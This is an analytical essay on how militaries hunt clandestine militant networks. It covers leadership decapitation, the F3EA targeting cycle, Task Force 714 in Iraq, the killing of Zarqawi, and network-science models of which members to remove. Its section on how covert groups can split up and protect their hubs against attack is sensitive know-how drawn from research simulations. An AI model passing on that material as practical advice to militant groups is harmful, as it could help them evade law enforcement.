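# Hunting militant networks and killing their leaders: how it works and what it achieves

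## Clandestine groups and the aims of a manhunt

A manhunt, in the military sense, is a campaign to find particular people and capture or kill them. Since the militant group al-Qaeda attacked the United States on 11 September 2001, the American government and its allies have relied on manhunts against militant groups around the world. These groups are clandestine networks, whose members hide their identities, locations and links from the state and often from one another. An army has to work out who belongs to such a network before it can attack them, which it does not have to do with a regiment.

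Governments hunted individual enemies long before 2001, but mostly in occasional operations. In March 1916 the Mexican revolutionary Pancho Villa raided Columbus, New Mexico, and President Woodrow Wilson sent General John Pershing over the border with several thousand troops to catch him. They scattered Villa's men but never caught him, and went home early in 1917. *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012), by the political scientist Patrick Johnston, lists several later hunts that went better: Sri Lanka captured Rohana Wijeweera twice, once for each uprising by his communist movement; Peru captured Abimael Guzmán, who led the Shining Path guerrillas, in 1992; and Turkey captured the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan in 1999. In Johnston's view, each group lost or declined steeply soon afterwards.

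After the attacks of September 2001, manhunts went from occasional operations to standing policy. According to Tankel's *No Silver Bullets*, the introduction to a roundtable of scholars, the director of the CIA gave President George W. Bush a plan within days that covered operations against terrorists in 80 countries, and within a week Bush had signed an order that widened the agency's authority to use deadly force. The military's Joint Special Operations Command later received permission to pursue al-Qaeda in a number of countries, sometimes without the host government's consent. Barack Obama made drone strikes his main instrument, and Donald Trump loosened the rules that governed them. Tankel thinks the early campaign consisted overwhelmingly of manhunts. Craig Whiteside, a specialist on the Islamic State, argues in the same roundtable that this is an exaggeration, because the Pentagon's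 guidance listed the destruction of terrorist organisations as one of eight objectives and the United States also fought two very expensive counterinsurgency wars. The guidance is weak evidence against Tankel's claim, which is about what the government did rather than what it planned. The wars are better evidence, and because of them manhunts should not be credited or blamed for everything that happened to al-Qaeda.

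### How a clandestine group is built

The September 2001 plot had most of the usual parts of a clandestine group. The leaders, Osama bin Laden and his military chief, Mohammed Atef, set the aim and approved the targets. Below them were middle managers. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed ran the operation from Pakistan, Ramzi Binalshibh passed instructions between him and the hijackers, and two men in the United Arab Emirates handled money and travel. Couriers carried messages and escorted people between safe places. At the bottom were the cells, small teams whose members know each other and few others. Mohamed Atta led the men in the United States.

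Not every group has this shape. Some scholars expect secrecy to produce loose chains in which each member knows only his neighbours, while others expect a few well-connected hubs, because hubs help a group get work done. *Dynamic Patterns of Terrorist Networks* tests these two expectations against each other in a study of eleven Islamist attack networks. Still, hierarchy is common. For *Moral Hazard, Discipline, and the Management of Terrorist Organizations*, Shapiro and Siegel (2012) collected ninety memoirs by participants in terrorist groups from the 1880s onward. Sixty-five describe three or more levels of authority, and fifty-seven describe serious trouble between leaders and their subordinates.

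That trouble explains why militant groups keep records, which looks foolish for an illegal organisation. In the late 1990s Atef wrote to al-Qaeda's explosives expert to complain that the man had drawn 75,000 rupees for his family's air tickets, spent 40,000 and kept the rest. Shapiro and Siegel think leaders write such things down because they can rarely watch an operation and need a track record to tell bad luck from laziness. They also have few possible recruits, so they need punishments milder than expulsion. And records preserve information that would otherwise be lost when managers die or go to prison. But the files are dangerous if police find them. In November 1986 French police found a large store of documents belonging to ETA, the Basque separatist group, in a chair factory, and French and Spanish police used them for a series of damaging raids. A year later the police caught one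 of ETA's top leaders carrying a chart of the group's structure.

### The secrecy-efficiency trade-off

In *The terrorist's dilemma*, Jacob Shapiro asks how leaders control their members and whether the tools they use give governments an opening. A leader has to delegate tasks and money to people whose aims may differ slightly from his. They may want to use more violence, attack other targets or spend the money on themselves. He can check on them, but the police may discover any report, receipt or visit. If he stops checking, he is safer but loses control. In a review of the book, Marone (2014) distinguishes two drawbacks that Shapiro identifies. A group that communicates less wastes more of its money and has less say over whom its members attack.

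Network analysts use "efficiency" more broadly, to mean how easily information and help move around a group. In this sense, the secrecy-efficiency trade-off is the rule that whatever keeps a group hidden, such as fewer messages and smaller cells, also makes it less able to act. Valdis Krebs, a consultant who normally maps business teams, made rough estimates of this effect in *Mapping Networks of Terrorist Cells* (2002). He used newspaper reports to map the links among the nineteen September 11 hijackers, starting with the old ties of people who had lived or trained together. Only 16 per cent of the possible ties existed. A message between two hijackers would have had to travel 4.75 steps on average, a long way in a group of nineteen, and some men who boarded the same plane were more than two steps apart. When Krebs added six temporary links from known meetings, including one in Las Vegas,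 the average fell to 2.79 steps. A sparse network can therefore do its work through a few meetings and go quiet again, although the police have the best chance of noticing it during those meetings.

Krebs knew that his map was missing people and ties, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, found no credible evidence explaining why the hijackers made their trips to Las Vegas.

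The Commission's report contains a good example of a plot slowed by its own secrecy. In early June 2001 Khalid Sheikh Mohammed told Binalshibh to ask Atta for the date of the attack. A phone call could have settled this, but Binalshibh and Atta had arranged to talk in person in Kuala Lumpur. Binalshibh flew to Malaysia on a false Saudi passport, then learned that Atta was too busy to come. He stayed for about three weeks and returned to Germany by way of Bangkok. The two finally met in Spain on 9 July. Binalshibh would have preferred Berlin, but they knew too many people in Germany and feared that someone would see them together. Atta still could not name a day and asked for five or six more weeks. In mid-August he telephoned with the date in the form of a riddle about two branches, a slash and a lollipop (11/9, with the day first). Binalshibh entrusted the message to an old associate from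 Hamburg who, by both plotters' accounts, did not know what it meant. The associate left for Pakistan on 30 August, almost three months after Khalid Sheikh Mohammed had asked for the date and twelve days before the attack.

The journeys, the choice of Spain and the use of a human messenger were all precautions, and bin Laden, who was pressing for an early attack, had to wait for them. Secrecy was only one cause of the delay. Atta was also busy settling new arrivals and working out how to make the flights coincide, and he might have needed until August anyway. Much of this account comes from what Binalshibh and Mohammed said after their capture.

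On 16 August, immigration officers in Minnesota arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student to whom Binalshibh had wired money. Mohammed had kept Moussaoui away from the other operatives, and the arrest led investigators to none of them before the attacks. This isolation protected the plot, but it may also have kept news of the arrest from Mohammed, who heard about it only after 11 September. Binalshibh later claimed that the leaders might have cancelled the operation had they known.

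The trade-off has at least one exception. Between 1976 and 1979 the Provisional IRA, the main republican armed group in Northern Ireland, reorganised its military wing into cells, set up an internal security squad and trained members to resist interrogation. Shapiro acknowledges, as Marone points out, that the group became safer and more efficient without losing much control. Shapiro replies that the IRA had adopted a new "organizational technology" and that such innovations are rare. Marone asks what counts as such an innovation, which is a fair question, because without an answer the theory's defenders could explain away any exception. Perhaps the simplest reading is that a badly run group can become safer and more efficient at the same time, and faces the trade-off only after it has made the easy improvements.

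The trade-off between secrecy and efficiency suggests that pressure can damage a group even when it catches nobody, because frightened people talk less and move less. How much damage it does is uncertain. Drug-trafficking organisations face the same trade-off, and Manzi and Calderoni note in *A simulation approach to assess law enforcement intervention impact* that researchers know little about how the balance a group strikes affects its ability to withstand arrests.

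### Leaders, networks, prisons and graves

A manhunt can be either of two kinds of campaign. Leadership decapitation is the capture or killing of a group's top leader or leaders. Network targeting goes after many members, chosen for their roles and connections as well as their rank, such as a forger, a driver, or a courier whom three cells depend on. It usually runs as a repeating targeting cycle, in which the hunters use information from one raid to find targets for the next.

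A small drawing by the mathematician Jonathan Farley makes the difference visible. In the example that Farley (2003), in *Breaking Al Qaeda Cells*, gives, seven members, A to G, are joined by lines. If the police capture A, the other six can still reach one another. If they capture E and G, the network falls into two parts with no direct line between them. A person's rank appears nowhere in the drawing. A leader whom everyone admires may hold nothing together, and two people of no importance may hold together everything. (Real groups can draw new lines, which the diagram leaves out.)

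Public argument tends to blur the difference between targeting leaders and targeting networks. In *Leadership Decapitation* (2019), a book on whether targeting leaders works, Jordan notes that most American strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia hit lower-level operatives, so an official who defends "strikes on terrorist leaders" is often defending network targeting. Scholars also differ on who counts as a leader. Jordan counts arrests and killings across a group's leadership. Johnston counts only the most powerful figure or figures, because he found the middle ranks of secret groups too hard to identify reliably.

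Both of them group captures and killings together, which for some purposes hides important differences. A prisoner can provide intelligence. Johnston recounts how Italian authorities used information from captured leaders of the Red Brigades, a left-wing armed group, to dismantle what remained of it. Killing a leader yields at most his papers and phone, and only if somebody goes to collect them, which a drone cannot do. But capture requires sending people into places where they may die or where the local government has not agreed to let them in. The Obama administration said that it preferred capture and would kill where capture was impossible or too risky, an exception that covers many cases in remote areas.

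### Five measures of success

Whether a manhunt has worked depends on what it was for, and there are at least five candidates.

The most ambitious aim of a manhunt is to end the group, whether it dissolves, surrenders or stops operating. A second is to reduce the number of attacks. A third is to make attacks less lethal. Analysts measure lethality as deaths per attack or as total deaths, and the two can move in opposite directions. A fourth is to reduce the group's capability, so that it can no longer do something it used to do, such as build large bombs or send people abroad. Johnston argues that losing skilled commanders and planners can matter even if the group survives.

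The last aim is to gain time, because people in hiding plan slowly or not at all. In July or early August 2001, al-Qaeda's camps went on alert, members dispersed with their families, and bin Laden disappeared for about thirty days, according to evidence gathered by the 9/11 Commission. The hijackers, already in the United States, carried on. A month of disruption to the leadership did nothing to stop the plot, which no longer needed the leaders day to day. Delay is therefore a gain only if it affects people the plot still depends on, or if the hunter uses the time.

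In a hypothetical case, the army kills a group's leader, who was the only member a certain explosives dealer trusted. His deputy has rifles but no explosives, and he orders a series of shootings to prove that the group is still active. Jordan mentions this motive as one reason violence can rise after a leader's death.

| Measure | Six months before | Six months after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group's end | Active | Active, under the deputy | Failure |
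| Number of attacks | 30 | 45 | Failure |
| Lethality | 120 deaths, 4 per attack | 60 deaths, 1.3 per attack | Success |
| Capability | Two truck bombs a month | None | Success |
| Time | Airport attack due in a month | Airport attack still not ready | At least five months gained |

A minister could use the same accurate figures to call this killing a triumph that a critic could use to call it a blunder. The assessment also depends on the date chosen, because the lethality and capability rows may both reverse within a year if the deputy finds another dealer in the seventh month. The table also doesn't establish that the killing caused any of the changes, since the dealer might have been about to retire.

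In real cases, a group's attacks are also hard to count. Jordan credited al-Qaeda in Iraq with five attacks in 2006, a figure from a widely used public database. Whiteside objected that his own collection holds 1,104 statements that the group issued that year, over 90 per cent of which claim one or more attacks. Militants exaggerate, but exaggeration is unlikely to explain so large a gap, and from the middle of 2006 coalition and Iraqi reports recorded at least 1,000 attacks a week by all the groups fighting in the country. Whiteside is clearly right on this point. A study that uses the low figure could miss a large rise or fall in the group's violence.

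Johnston makes a different criticism of earlier scholars. Most of them, he writes, counted the removal of a leader as a failure unless the group collapsed quickly and decisively, which ignores the other four measures. His own study asks separately whether the war ended, whether the government won, how intense the violence was and how often insurgents attacked. He finds that decapitation helps governments. Jordan also looks at more than survival but concludes that decapitation is ineffective overall, so the choice of measure cannot fully explain their disagreement.

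Governments rarely say in advance which result they want. When an American air strike killed Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq, in June 2006, President Bush announced a "severe blow" to al-Qaeda. When the group lost his successor in 2010, the Obama administration spoke of a "major setback". Either phrase could describe success on any of the five measures except the first.

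## How one raid leads to the next

A raid on a safe house can show an army where to raid next, because the house may contain a phone, a notebook and a man who knows where other members of the network sleep. Destroying a column of tanks reveals almost nothing about where the next column is. *Fusion Nodes* (Shaw, Mackenzie and Pollio, 2011), a thesis by three US Army majors, uses this contrast to explain why the army's standard procedure for choosing targets suits tanks better than clandestine networks.

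Special operations forces target networks using a cycle of find, fix, finish, exploit and analyze, or F3EA. Finding someone means learning that he matters, fixing him means establishing where he is at a particular moment, and finishing him means capturing or killing him. Exploitation extracts information from the people, papers and devices that the raiders bring back, and analysis uses it to identify the next person to look for. Armies had long practised the first three steps. *Employing ISR* (Flynn, Juergens and Cantrell, 2008), a paper on intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, calls the last two the main effort because they supply the starting points for another round.

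Some units add a D for "disseminate". Faint and Harris (2012) argue in *F3EAD* that the extra letter is needed because units hoard what they learn unless sharing is a separate step. People who leave it out think sharing is already implied, so the two versions are nearly the same procedure.

The cycle also needs a larger share of people searching for targets than an infantry battalion has, because a man in hiding is hard to locate and fairly easy to overpower. A battalion of about 500 typically has three to five intelligence specialists, according to Shaw and his co-authors.

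### The five stages

The find stage starts from scraps of information, such as a name from an informer, an intercepted call or an address from an earlier raid. Intelligence officers compare them and pick a start point, meaning a person or place worth watching. An aircraft crew needs a start point because a camera sharp enough to follow one man covers only a small patch of ground. If the informer is wrong, the crew may spend days watching a family that has nothing to do with the group.

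Fixing means trying to get from the start point to a location precise enough to act on. The hunters combine sources because each leaves something out. An intercepted signal can place a phone without showing who is carrying it. A camera can follow a man without identifying him, and an informer may know what the man intends but not which house he is in. The hunters also build up what soldiers call a pattern of life: where he sleeps, who visits and how he travels. Flynn and colleagues report that some video analysts came to recognise a target by his walk. Flynn and colleagues also recommend keeping three aircraft over a set of targets day and night, which lets crews follow a visitor home while still watching the original house. Crews still lose cars in traffic, and commanders get impatient and strike too early.

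Before the finish, the commander decides what evidence will trigger a raid, such as an informer's report confirmed by the video. The strike team prefers to go at night, when the man is in bed and his neighbours are asleep. Even a well-executed raid can waste the earlier work if the team has only a name and an address, because it doesn't know what else in the house is important. It may capture the right man but leave behind an important phone.

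Exploitation begins before the team leaves the raid site. Shaw and colleagues describe raiders in Iraq's Diyala province who photographed, bagged and labelled papers, sketched the rooms, questioned the men separately and sent data to their base by satellite. The sketch helps an interrogator work out which phone belonged to which prisoner. Specialists at the base then examine the material more slowly and thoroughly, and national agencies take whatever the base can't handle.

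Analysts compare the new material with what they already had, draw the links and propose new start points. After a raid, the group has to work out who is missing, what he was carrying and how the hunters found him, so for a short while the hunters know more about the damage than the group does. If the analysts take too long, the network will have moved and their picture of it will be out of date.

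### Task Force 714

In October 2003, General Stanley McChrystal took over Task Force 714, the American special operations force hunting militants in Iraq and the surrounding region. His raiders were superb at the finish stage, but the rest of the cycle hardly worked. He concluded that "we were losing to an enemy" his force should have dominated (quoted in Shultz, 2017, *U.S. Counterterrorism Operations during the Iraq War*).

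In the Brookings Institution's *The Evolution of Joint Special Operations Command* (2013), the transcript of a public conversation, McChrystal said he had teams at 14 or 15 locations. Each had about fifteen raiders, one intelligence specialist and a connection too slow to send images or large documents. The raiders put captured papers, phones and computers in sandbags or rubbish bags, attached a note and sent them to headquarters in Baghdad. McChrystal found a room stacked with bags. The staff got to them weeks later and probably never read many of them. He said one bag might have held a map to where Zarqawi was hiding that day. Liam Collins, a retired colonel, wrote for the Modern War Institute that teams meanwhile sat idle for days waiting for a lead.

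Divided responsibility made the delays worse. One agency would find a man, another would track him from the air, the raiders would seize him, and other units would question him and read his papers. Soldiers called the gaps between these groups "blinks". Each organisation wanted to finish its own work before passing it on, and each handover lost time and some of the context.

In the summer of 2004 Colonel Bennet Sacolick, who commanded McChrystal's force in Iraq, showed him a slide with the five words of F3EA. Sacolick's deputy, Colonel Scott Miller, had outlined the cycle earlier that year. Building an organisation that could carry out the stages without long pauses between them was harder than naming them, and took until about the end of 2005.

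McChrystal set up two joint interagency task forces, each of which put people from the military, the CIA and other intelligence agencies in one place. The one in Afghanistan concentrated on al-Qaeda's senior leaders and the one in Iraq on foreign fighters. Some agencies sent excellent people, but others sent people they wanted out of their own offices, and some told their delegates to share no information.

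The interrogation staff grew from about a dozen to more than a hundred. Interrogators, analysts and linguists worked in teams of two or three, often with help from the raiders who had made the capture. McChrystal says he forbade abuse, and he argued that torture corrodes the force that uses it. He also thought it helped the enemy recruit, since many foreign fighters said the photographs of abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib were their reason for coming to Iraq. McChrystal is describing prisons under his own command, so his account is better evidence of his policy than of how every prisoner was treated.

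He created a team to sort captured documents and devices, and bought satellite capacity to send their contents to specialists in Washington. Soon those specialists were discussing the material by video link within hours of a raid.

The task force had one Predator drone and one helicopter with a camera in 2003. It later had dozens of aircraft, including six small commercial planes that the military had gutted and filled with sensors. An early success came in Fallujah in the summer of 2004, when insurgents controlled the city. The task force captured a truck of ammunition leaving the city, traced it back to a house, watched the house from above and bombed it. Munitions inside kept exploding for about twenty minutes.

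Aerial video also made raids smaller. In a traditional raid, 20 people might enter the target while 100 others guarded the area or supported them. With a camera overhead, McChrystal was willing to send the 20 alone, so the same 120 people could hit six targets.

A daily video briefing coordinated this work. By 2007, thousands of people joined it from as many as 72 locations. McChrystal used it to explain priorities and let the teams decide what to raid and when. Not everyone shared his priorities at first. A drone pilot in the United States once turned away from a target to avoid losing the aircraft in approaching bad weather, but McChrystal would rather have let it crash. McChrystal began to post his own liaison officers beside the pilots.

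McChrystal told the Brookings Institution audience that the force carried out 18 raids in all of Iraq in August 2004 and 300 in August 2006, or about ten a night. At first, the teams took up to two weeks to get from one target to a second. By 2006 they could raid three targets in a night, including two they had known nothing about at dusk. Faster exploitation clearly mattered, but the force also had more aircraft and smaller raiding parties, and the totals don't show how much each contributed.

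### The hunt for Zarqawi

The hunt for Abu Musab al-Zarqawi went through the same five stages, but much more slowly. The decisive lead came from a prisoner. Interrogators talked to him daily for weeks about his family and his shame at belonging to a group that killed so many innocent Iraqis, and he eventually helped them locate Zarqawi's spiritual adviser.

The task force then watched the adviser for weeks. Arresting him would have produced one more prisoner and quite possibly warned Zarqawi. Flynn and his co-authors write that tracking and observing the network took more than 600 hours of surveillance, equivalent to keeping one aircraft overhead for 25 days without a break. The crews learned where to look from informers, prisoners and intercepted signals.

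On 7 June 2006 the surveillance led to a house about five miles outside Baqubah. American F-16s dropped two 500-pound bombs on it and killed Zarqawi. Special operations troops secured the area shortly afterwards and collected a large amount of material, which analysts searched for the names of his associates.

The air strike removed the risk that Zarqawi would escape before a raiding party arrived, but it also meant nobody could question him. Flynn and his co-authors write that capture is normally better.

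### When a campaign feeds itself

Speed and prisoners matter so much because they raise r, the average number of new targets that a raid yields and that the force can reach before the information goes stale. The number of raids grows from one round to the next if r is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. If r is 1.5, twenty raids lead to thirty, and thirty to forty-five. If r is 0.5, twenty lead to ten, then five, and the campaign soon runs out of targets.

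Suppose, with invented numbers, that searching a house yields 0.8 good leads on average if the force acts at once, and that a prisoner yields another 0.8. Suppose also that half of all leads go stale each week, because people move house and change phones. A raid that produces L leads, followed by a delay of d days, then has

r = L × (1/2)^(d/7)

where L is 1.6 with a prisoner and 0.8 without one. In the table, a round means all the raids that come from the previous round's leads.

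| Delay | r with a prisoner | r if the raiders kill the target and search the house | Raids in the sixth round with prisoners, starting from 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.40 | 0.20 | Fewer than 1 |
| 7 days | 0.80 | 0.40 | 7 |
| 3 days | 1.19 | 0.59 | 48 |
| 1 day | 1.45 | 0.72 | 128 |

When raids yield prisoners, the campaign sustains itself only if the delay is shorter than about five days. It cannot sustain itself without prisoners, because r cannot exceed 0.8 even if the analysts work instantly. At a delay of one day, the force must take a prisoner in roughly 38 per cent of its raids to sustain the campaign. A drone strike that nobody follows up on the ground has an r of zero.

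A campaign can continue even when r is below 1, because informers and intercepted calls also supply leads. If they supply ten leads per round, the campaign settles at 10/(1 − r) raids per round, which is about seventeen when r is 0.4 and fifty when r is 0.8. Better exploitation is therefore worthwhile even if r stays below 1.

Real leads also go out of date at different rates. An address may be useless in three days, while the identity of a man's religious adviser can stay useful for months, which is why the task force could spend weeks on one prisoner in the Zarqawi hunt and still get something valuable. The value of r also changes as a campaign goes on, because more leads point to people already in custody and the survivors become more careful. According to the Modern War Institute article, many al-Qaeda fighters in Iraq began sleeping in suicide vests to avoid capture, so that a raid on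 them would fall in the table's killing column rather than its prisoner column.

The task force's raid counts are not enough to estimate r. If each round lasts two weeks, an r of only about 1.06 would take the task force from 18 raids a month to 300 in two years. Extra troops and aircraft working through a backlog of leads could have produced the same rise with an r below 1.

### Where the cycle breaks down

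The most obvious weakness is that leads go stale. The Wilson Quarterly (2011), summarising an article by McChrystal, quotes him as saying that slow exploitation of intelligence gave targets "time to flee". But a team that acts on a phone number within the hour has little time to check whose it is. McChrystal maintains that accuracy rose along with the number of raids, though he gave no figures. A raid on the wrong household may do more harm than the time saved does good.

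The cycle also requires a great deal of surveillance. Flynn and his co-authors oppose dividing aircraft equally among units, even if some must go without, because a few hours over each of many places reveals little about any of them. McChrystal told his superiors that doubling his aerial video would more than double his effectiveness, and he says it did. He was then competing with other commands for the aircraft, and he didn't explain how he had measured effectiveness. Still, it is hard to see how the task force could have fixed so many people without that much surveillance.

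Outside a war zone, even a rich military may be unable to run the full cycle. A leaked Pentagon study, which The Intercept published as *Small Footprint Operations*, compares the Horn of Africa with Iraq and Afghanistan. In the Horn, limits on American forces restricted their ability to collect and exploit intelligence. Relatively few people there met the criteria for targeting, and getting and keeping each approval took a lot of surveillance.

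In Iraq the task force lost much of its freedom in June 2009. Under an agreement between the two governments, American combat troops could no longer operate in the cities, and they needed Iraqi-approved warrants for suspects. The Americans tried to keep the cycle going through Iraqi units but ran into trouble at every stage. According to Shaw and colleagues, the Iraqis relied on informers to find people and had no surveillance aircraft to fix their location. They often rushed out on a single tip and found the man gone. When they did catch someone, they tended to drive him away without searching the house. They also had no dedicated analysts. When the Americans asked an Iraqi intelligence officer in the north how the people on his numbered list of 400 targets were connected, he answered that they were all bad.

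Some of the obstacles were legal. An Iraqi unit needed its superiors' permission and a warrant before following up a lead, so the Americans in Diyala asked the commander and a judge to leave their mobile phones on during operations. Sometimes neither answered. Things improved in Diyala in 2010, once the Americans worked directly with the police units that carried out the raids. Most of this testimony comes from one anonymous American soldier, and Iraqi officers might have described the same events differently. They may also have had good reason to be cautious, since under Saddam Hussein an officer could be killed for passing on wrong information.

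Even when every stage works, the number of raids measures only what the hunters do, and the enemy may still be doing well. In December 2015 the Pentagon promised lawmakers a "virtuous cycle" against the Islamic State, in which better intelligence would produce "more targets, more raids and more momentum", as quoted in The War Zone's *How a Secretive Special Operations Task Force Is Taking the Fight*. All three describe the campaign rather than the state of the Islamic State itself. If a force removes 200 members a month from a group that recruits 250, the group grows, even if r is well above 1 and the force is carrying out more raids than ever.

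*The Irreducible Minimum* (Shultz, 2018), which is based on interviews with Task Force 714's commanders, reports that they aimed to remove al-Qaeda in Iraq's mid-level managers faster than the group could replace them, and to leave it with younger and less experienced ones. McChrystal's deputy, William McRaven, said they also tracked how long a damaged bomb-making unit took to recover. Recovery time is a much better measure than the number of raids. But the task force never knew how many managers al-Qaeda in Iraq had, so it couldn't calculate what share it had removed.

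Keith Dear, who has written about the targeting of leaders, objected in a comment on Faint and Harris's article that the cycle feeds itself and so keeps running even when it under-delivers. LobeLog's *Management by McChrystal* accepts that raids rose to 300 a month but calls the methods "Effective But Counterproductive". During the war, the military writer Max Boot visited the task force and told McChrystal that his people were getting great at something strategically irrelevant. McChrystal recalled in 2013 that this had hurt his feelings, but he had come to think Boot was largely right. The raids held al-Qaeda in Iraq down, but their effect in an area wore off unless other forces were there to keep the group from coming back.

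## Choosing whom to remove from a network

A force that can raid ten houses a night still has to choose which ones. An analyst can help by drawing the group as Farley drew his seven members, then removing people from the drawing one at a time to see what is left. A line, or link, between two people may mean that they talk, that they once shared a flat or that one pays the other, so two analysts with the same files can draw different networks.

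An invented group of nine has two cells linked by a courier, F. A commands the first cell and knows its other members, B, C, D and E. B also knows D, and C also knows E. G heads the second cell and knows its other members, H and I, who know each other. F deals with D and E in the first cell and only with G in the second.

The simplest score is degree centrality, the share of the other members whom a person knows. In a group of n people,

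degree centrality of v = (number of v's links) / (n − 1)

Betweenness centrality measures how often a person stands on the shortest route between two others:

betweenness of v = sum, over all pairs s and t, of (shortest routes from s to t through v) / (all shortest routes from s to t)

D and E, for example, can reach each other in two steps through either A or F, so A and F get half a point each for that pair. F also gets a full point for each of the 15 pairs with one member in each cell, which brings his total to 15.5.

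| Member | Links | Degree centrality | Betweenness | What is left if he goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the commander | 4 | 0.50 | 3.5 | One piece of 8 |
| F, the courier | 3 | 0.38 | 15.5 | Pieces of 5 and 3 |
| G, head of the second cell | 3 | 0.38 | 12 | Pieces of 6 and 2 |
| D and E | 3 each | 0.38 | 6 each | One piece of 8 |
| B, C, H and I | 2 each | 0.25 | 0 | One piece of 8 |

A has the most links and the highest rank, yet if the army captures him, the other eight can still reach one another. Some messages take longer, because those between B and C now have to go through D, F and E. Capturing F instead leaves a cell of five and a cell of three with no contact between them. If the army then captures A as well, the other four people in his cell are split into two pairs. The effect of capturing A therefore depends on whether F has already been captured, which is a reason to plan removals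 as a set. Nobody knows a fast way to find the best set in a large network. *Network disruption via continuous batch removal* discusses this difficulty. Many methods simply rank people by scores like these two and work down the list.

### Hubs, and how a group can protect them

In many networks, newcomers attach themselves to people who already have plenty of contacts, and a few hubs come to hold much of the network together. Random arrests rarely hit a hub, so they do little damage to such a network. Targeting the hubs does far more damage. In 2000 the network scientists Albert, Jeong and Barabási showed that removing them one after another eventually makes the largest connected piece collapse. Nagaraja and Anderson, in *The topology of covert conflict*, compare the problem to a county with a single telephone exchange, where one fire cuts everybody off.

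Nagaraja and Anderson then simulate a group that can respond to attacks. It has 400 members and a few hubs. In each round an attacker who can see the whole network removes some members, typically ten. The group recruits the same number, and the survivors rearrange their links using only what they know locally. Recruitment alone hardly helps. The network breaks up in two rounds without recruits, in three if recruits make contacts at random, and in four if they seek out the hubs.

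Splitting up the hubs protects the network better, though how much better depends on the method. In one version, an exposed hub shares his outside contacts among a ring of people, each of whom knows only his two neighbours in the ring. The network lasts about a dozen rounds and then collapses completely. In another version, he shares them among a clique, a cell where everybody knows everybody. If the attacker targets the people with the most links, the cliques lose a few members each round and the network stays in one piece. An attacker who switches to targeting the people with the highest betweenness splits the network in about the fourteenth round, but a piece of roughly 200 members survives, or almost 300 with cliques of twenty.

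The best defence they found combines cliques with delegation. A busy leader introduces two of his contacts to each other, such as a rich donor and a young militant who wants to carry out an attack, and then drops one of them. Delegation is slow, so the group has to start it about twenty rounds before the attack on the network begins.

The simulation leaves out interrogation. A prisoner from a clique of twenty can name nineteen others, and the targeting cycle depends on that kind of information, so the best defence in the simulation could be among the worst against a force that takes prisoners. The simulation also assumes that the group replaces every loss, which favours the group, and that the attacker has a perfect map of the network, which favours the attacker. For these reasons, its exact numbers deserve little weight. The more modest finding that a leader who is a hub can stop being one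 by handing over his contacts probably still holds.

### Tests on real groups

*Insurgency as Complex Network* (Ballinger, 2022) mapped the PKK, a Kurdish armed group that fights Turkey, using 19,115 photographs from the group's obituary website. Software recognised the faces and linked people who appeared together. Ballinger used the rewards that the Turkish government offers for wanted members as a stand-in for rank. Among 126 people, the number of links per photograph explained 54 per cent of the variation in rewards. When he left out the most wanted leaders, it explained only 11 per cent, so the method is much better at identifying the top leaders than at ranking the members below them.

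Ballinger then removed people at random from the 30 most central, to simulate an air force that strikes whichever commander it finds. Removing three usually made almost no difference. After 15 were removed, the network's largest connected piece was usually still well over 60 per cent of its original size. Even after 27 were removed, it was sometimes about a fifth of that size. Ballinger concludes that strikes on leaders are unlikely to defeat the PKK, because so many of its senior figures know one another.

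The map is a doubtful guide to what the PKK can do, though. The obituaries span two decades, so a path through the network may include people whose careers never overlapped. A recruit who once posed beside a commander doesn't necessarily take orders from him. A group might keep 60 per cent of its photographic ties and still be unable to plan an attack. Something similar happened to Jemaah Islamiyah, a jihadist group in South-East Asia. According to a study Ballinger cites, its local cells could not function without orders once its senior leaders were under arrest.

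Connectivity is also a poor guide if the group can replace the people it loses. Al-Qaeda in Iraq had a new leader about a week after Zarqawi's death. Callahan, Shakarian and colleagues (2012), in *Shaping Operations to Attack Robust Terror Networks*, start from that case and propose removing other members first, so that when the leader goes nobody is well placed to take over. To choose them, they use a score for the whole network:

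C = (N × d − 2M) / ((N − 1)(N − 2))

N is the number of members, M the number of links and d the best-connected member's number of links. C is 1 if everyone else deals only with one central person, and 0 if everyone has the same number of links. In the nine-person group, C is 0.21. Capturing F raises it to 0.33, because A then has four links and nobody else has more than two.

In five real terrorist networks, Callahan and colleagues raised C by between 17 and 45 per cent by removing at most 12 per cent of the members. Their method allows for a "no strike" list of people who can't be targeted, such as informers. But a higher C is a change in the network diagram, and it doesn't establish that the group will take longer to find a new leader, who might come from outside or be promoted because of his reputation.

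In *A New Framework for Network Disruption*, Martonosi, Altner and colleagues (2011) instead propose removing people around an important member so that more traffic has to pass through him, which should make him easier to catch. In the nine-person group, capturing A raises F's betweenness from 55 to 76 per cent of the maximum possible. Martonosi and colleagues found at least one helpful removal in every simulated 100-person network they tried. But each network usually had only one to three really good choices, so a small mistake in the map could lead the hunters to the wrong person.

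Public Safety Canada's *Criminal Network Disruption* (2016) summarises a 2014 study by Duijn, Kashirin and Sloot, who reconstructed a Dutch cannabis-growing network from four years of police intelligence and arrest records. They simulated five strategies for choosing whom to remove, two based on people's connections, two on their skills and one on random selection, along with three ways the network might recover. None of the strategies disrupted the network. In some cases it became more efficient, probably because it had been badly organised and the losses forced it to improve.

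Duijn and his co-authors still favour persistent pressure. They found young networks easier to disrupt, and they expect an older network to become more visible as it reorganises, which would give the police new openings. Van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees (2025) disagree about visibility in *The Paradox of Intervention*. They fitted a simulation to Dutch police intelligence from 2006 to 2023, in which criminals weigh the benefit of each contact against its risk. In the simulation, arresting people with high betweenness was among the best ways to reduce crime, but the effect faded. Some interventions left a sparser network that was harder for the police to see, with as much crime as before or more. Militants face death or long imprisonment, so a network of them seems more likely to become harder to see than easier, given how much al-Qaeda's plotters were already willing to sacrifice for secrecy.

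If networks recover, the speed of strikes matters as much as the choice of target. *Topology, robustness, and structural controllability*, a study of Brazilian police intelligence, notes that police can treat a network's structure as fixed only if they strike again before it has reorganized.

Catching the right people is harder in practice than in a simulation. Between 2014 and 2016, Brazil's federal police raided a child-abuse ring on the dark web. Da Cunha, MacCarron and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing police topological efficiency in a major sting operation*, found that the arrests damaged the ring's connectivity about as much as random losses would have. To break it up completely, the police would have had to target roughly 60 per cent of its core users. Duxbury and Haynie (2020), in *The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks*, simulated attacks on a darknet drug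 market with 7,295 users and found that removing the most important users worked well only on a large scale.

### The people missing from the map

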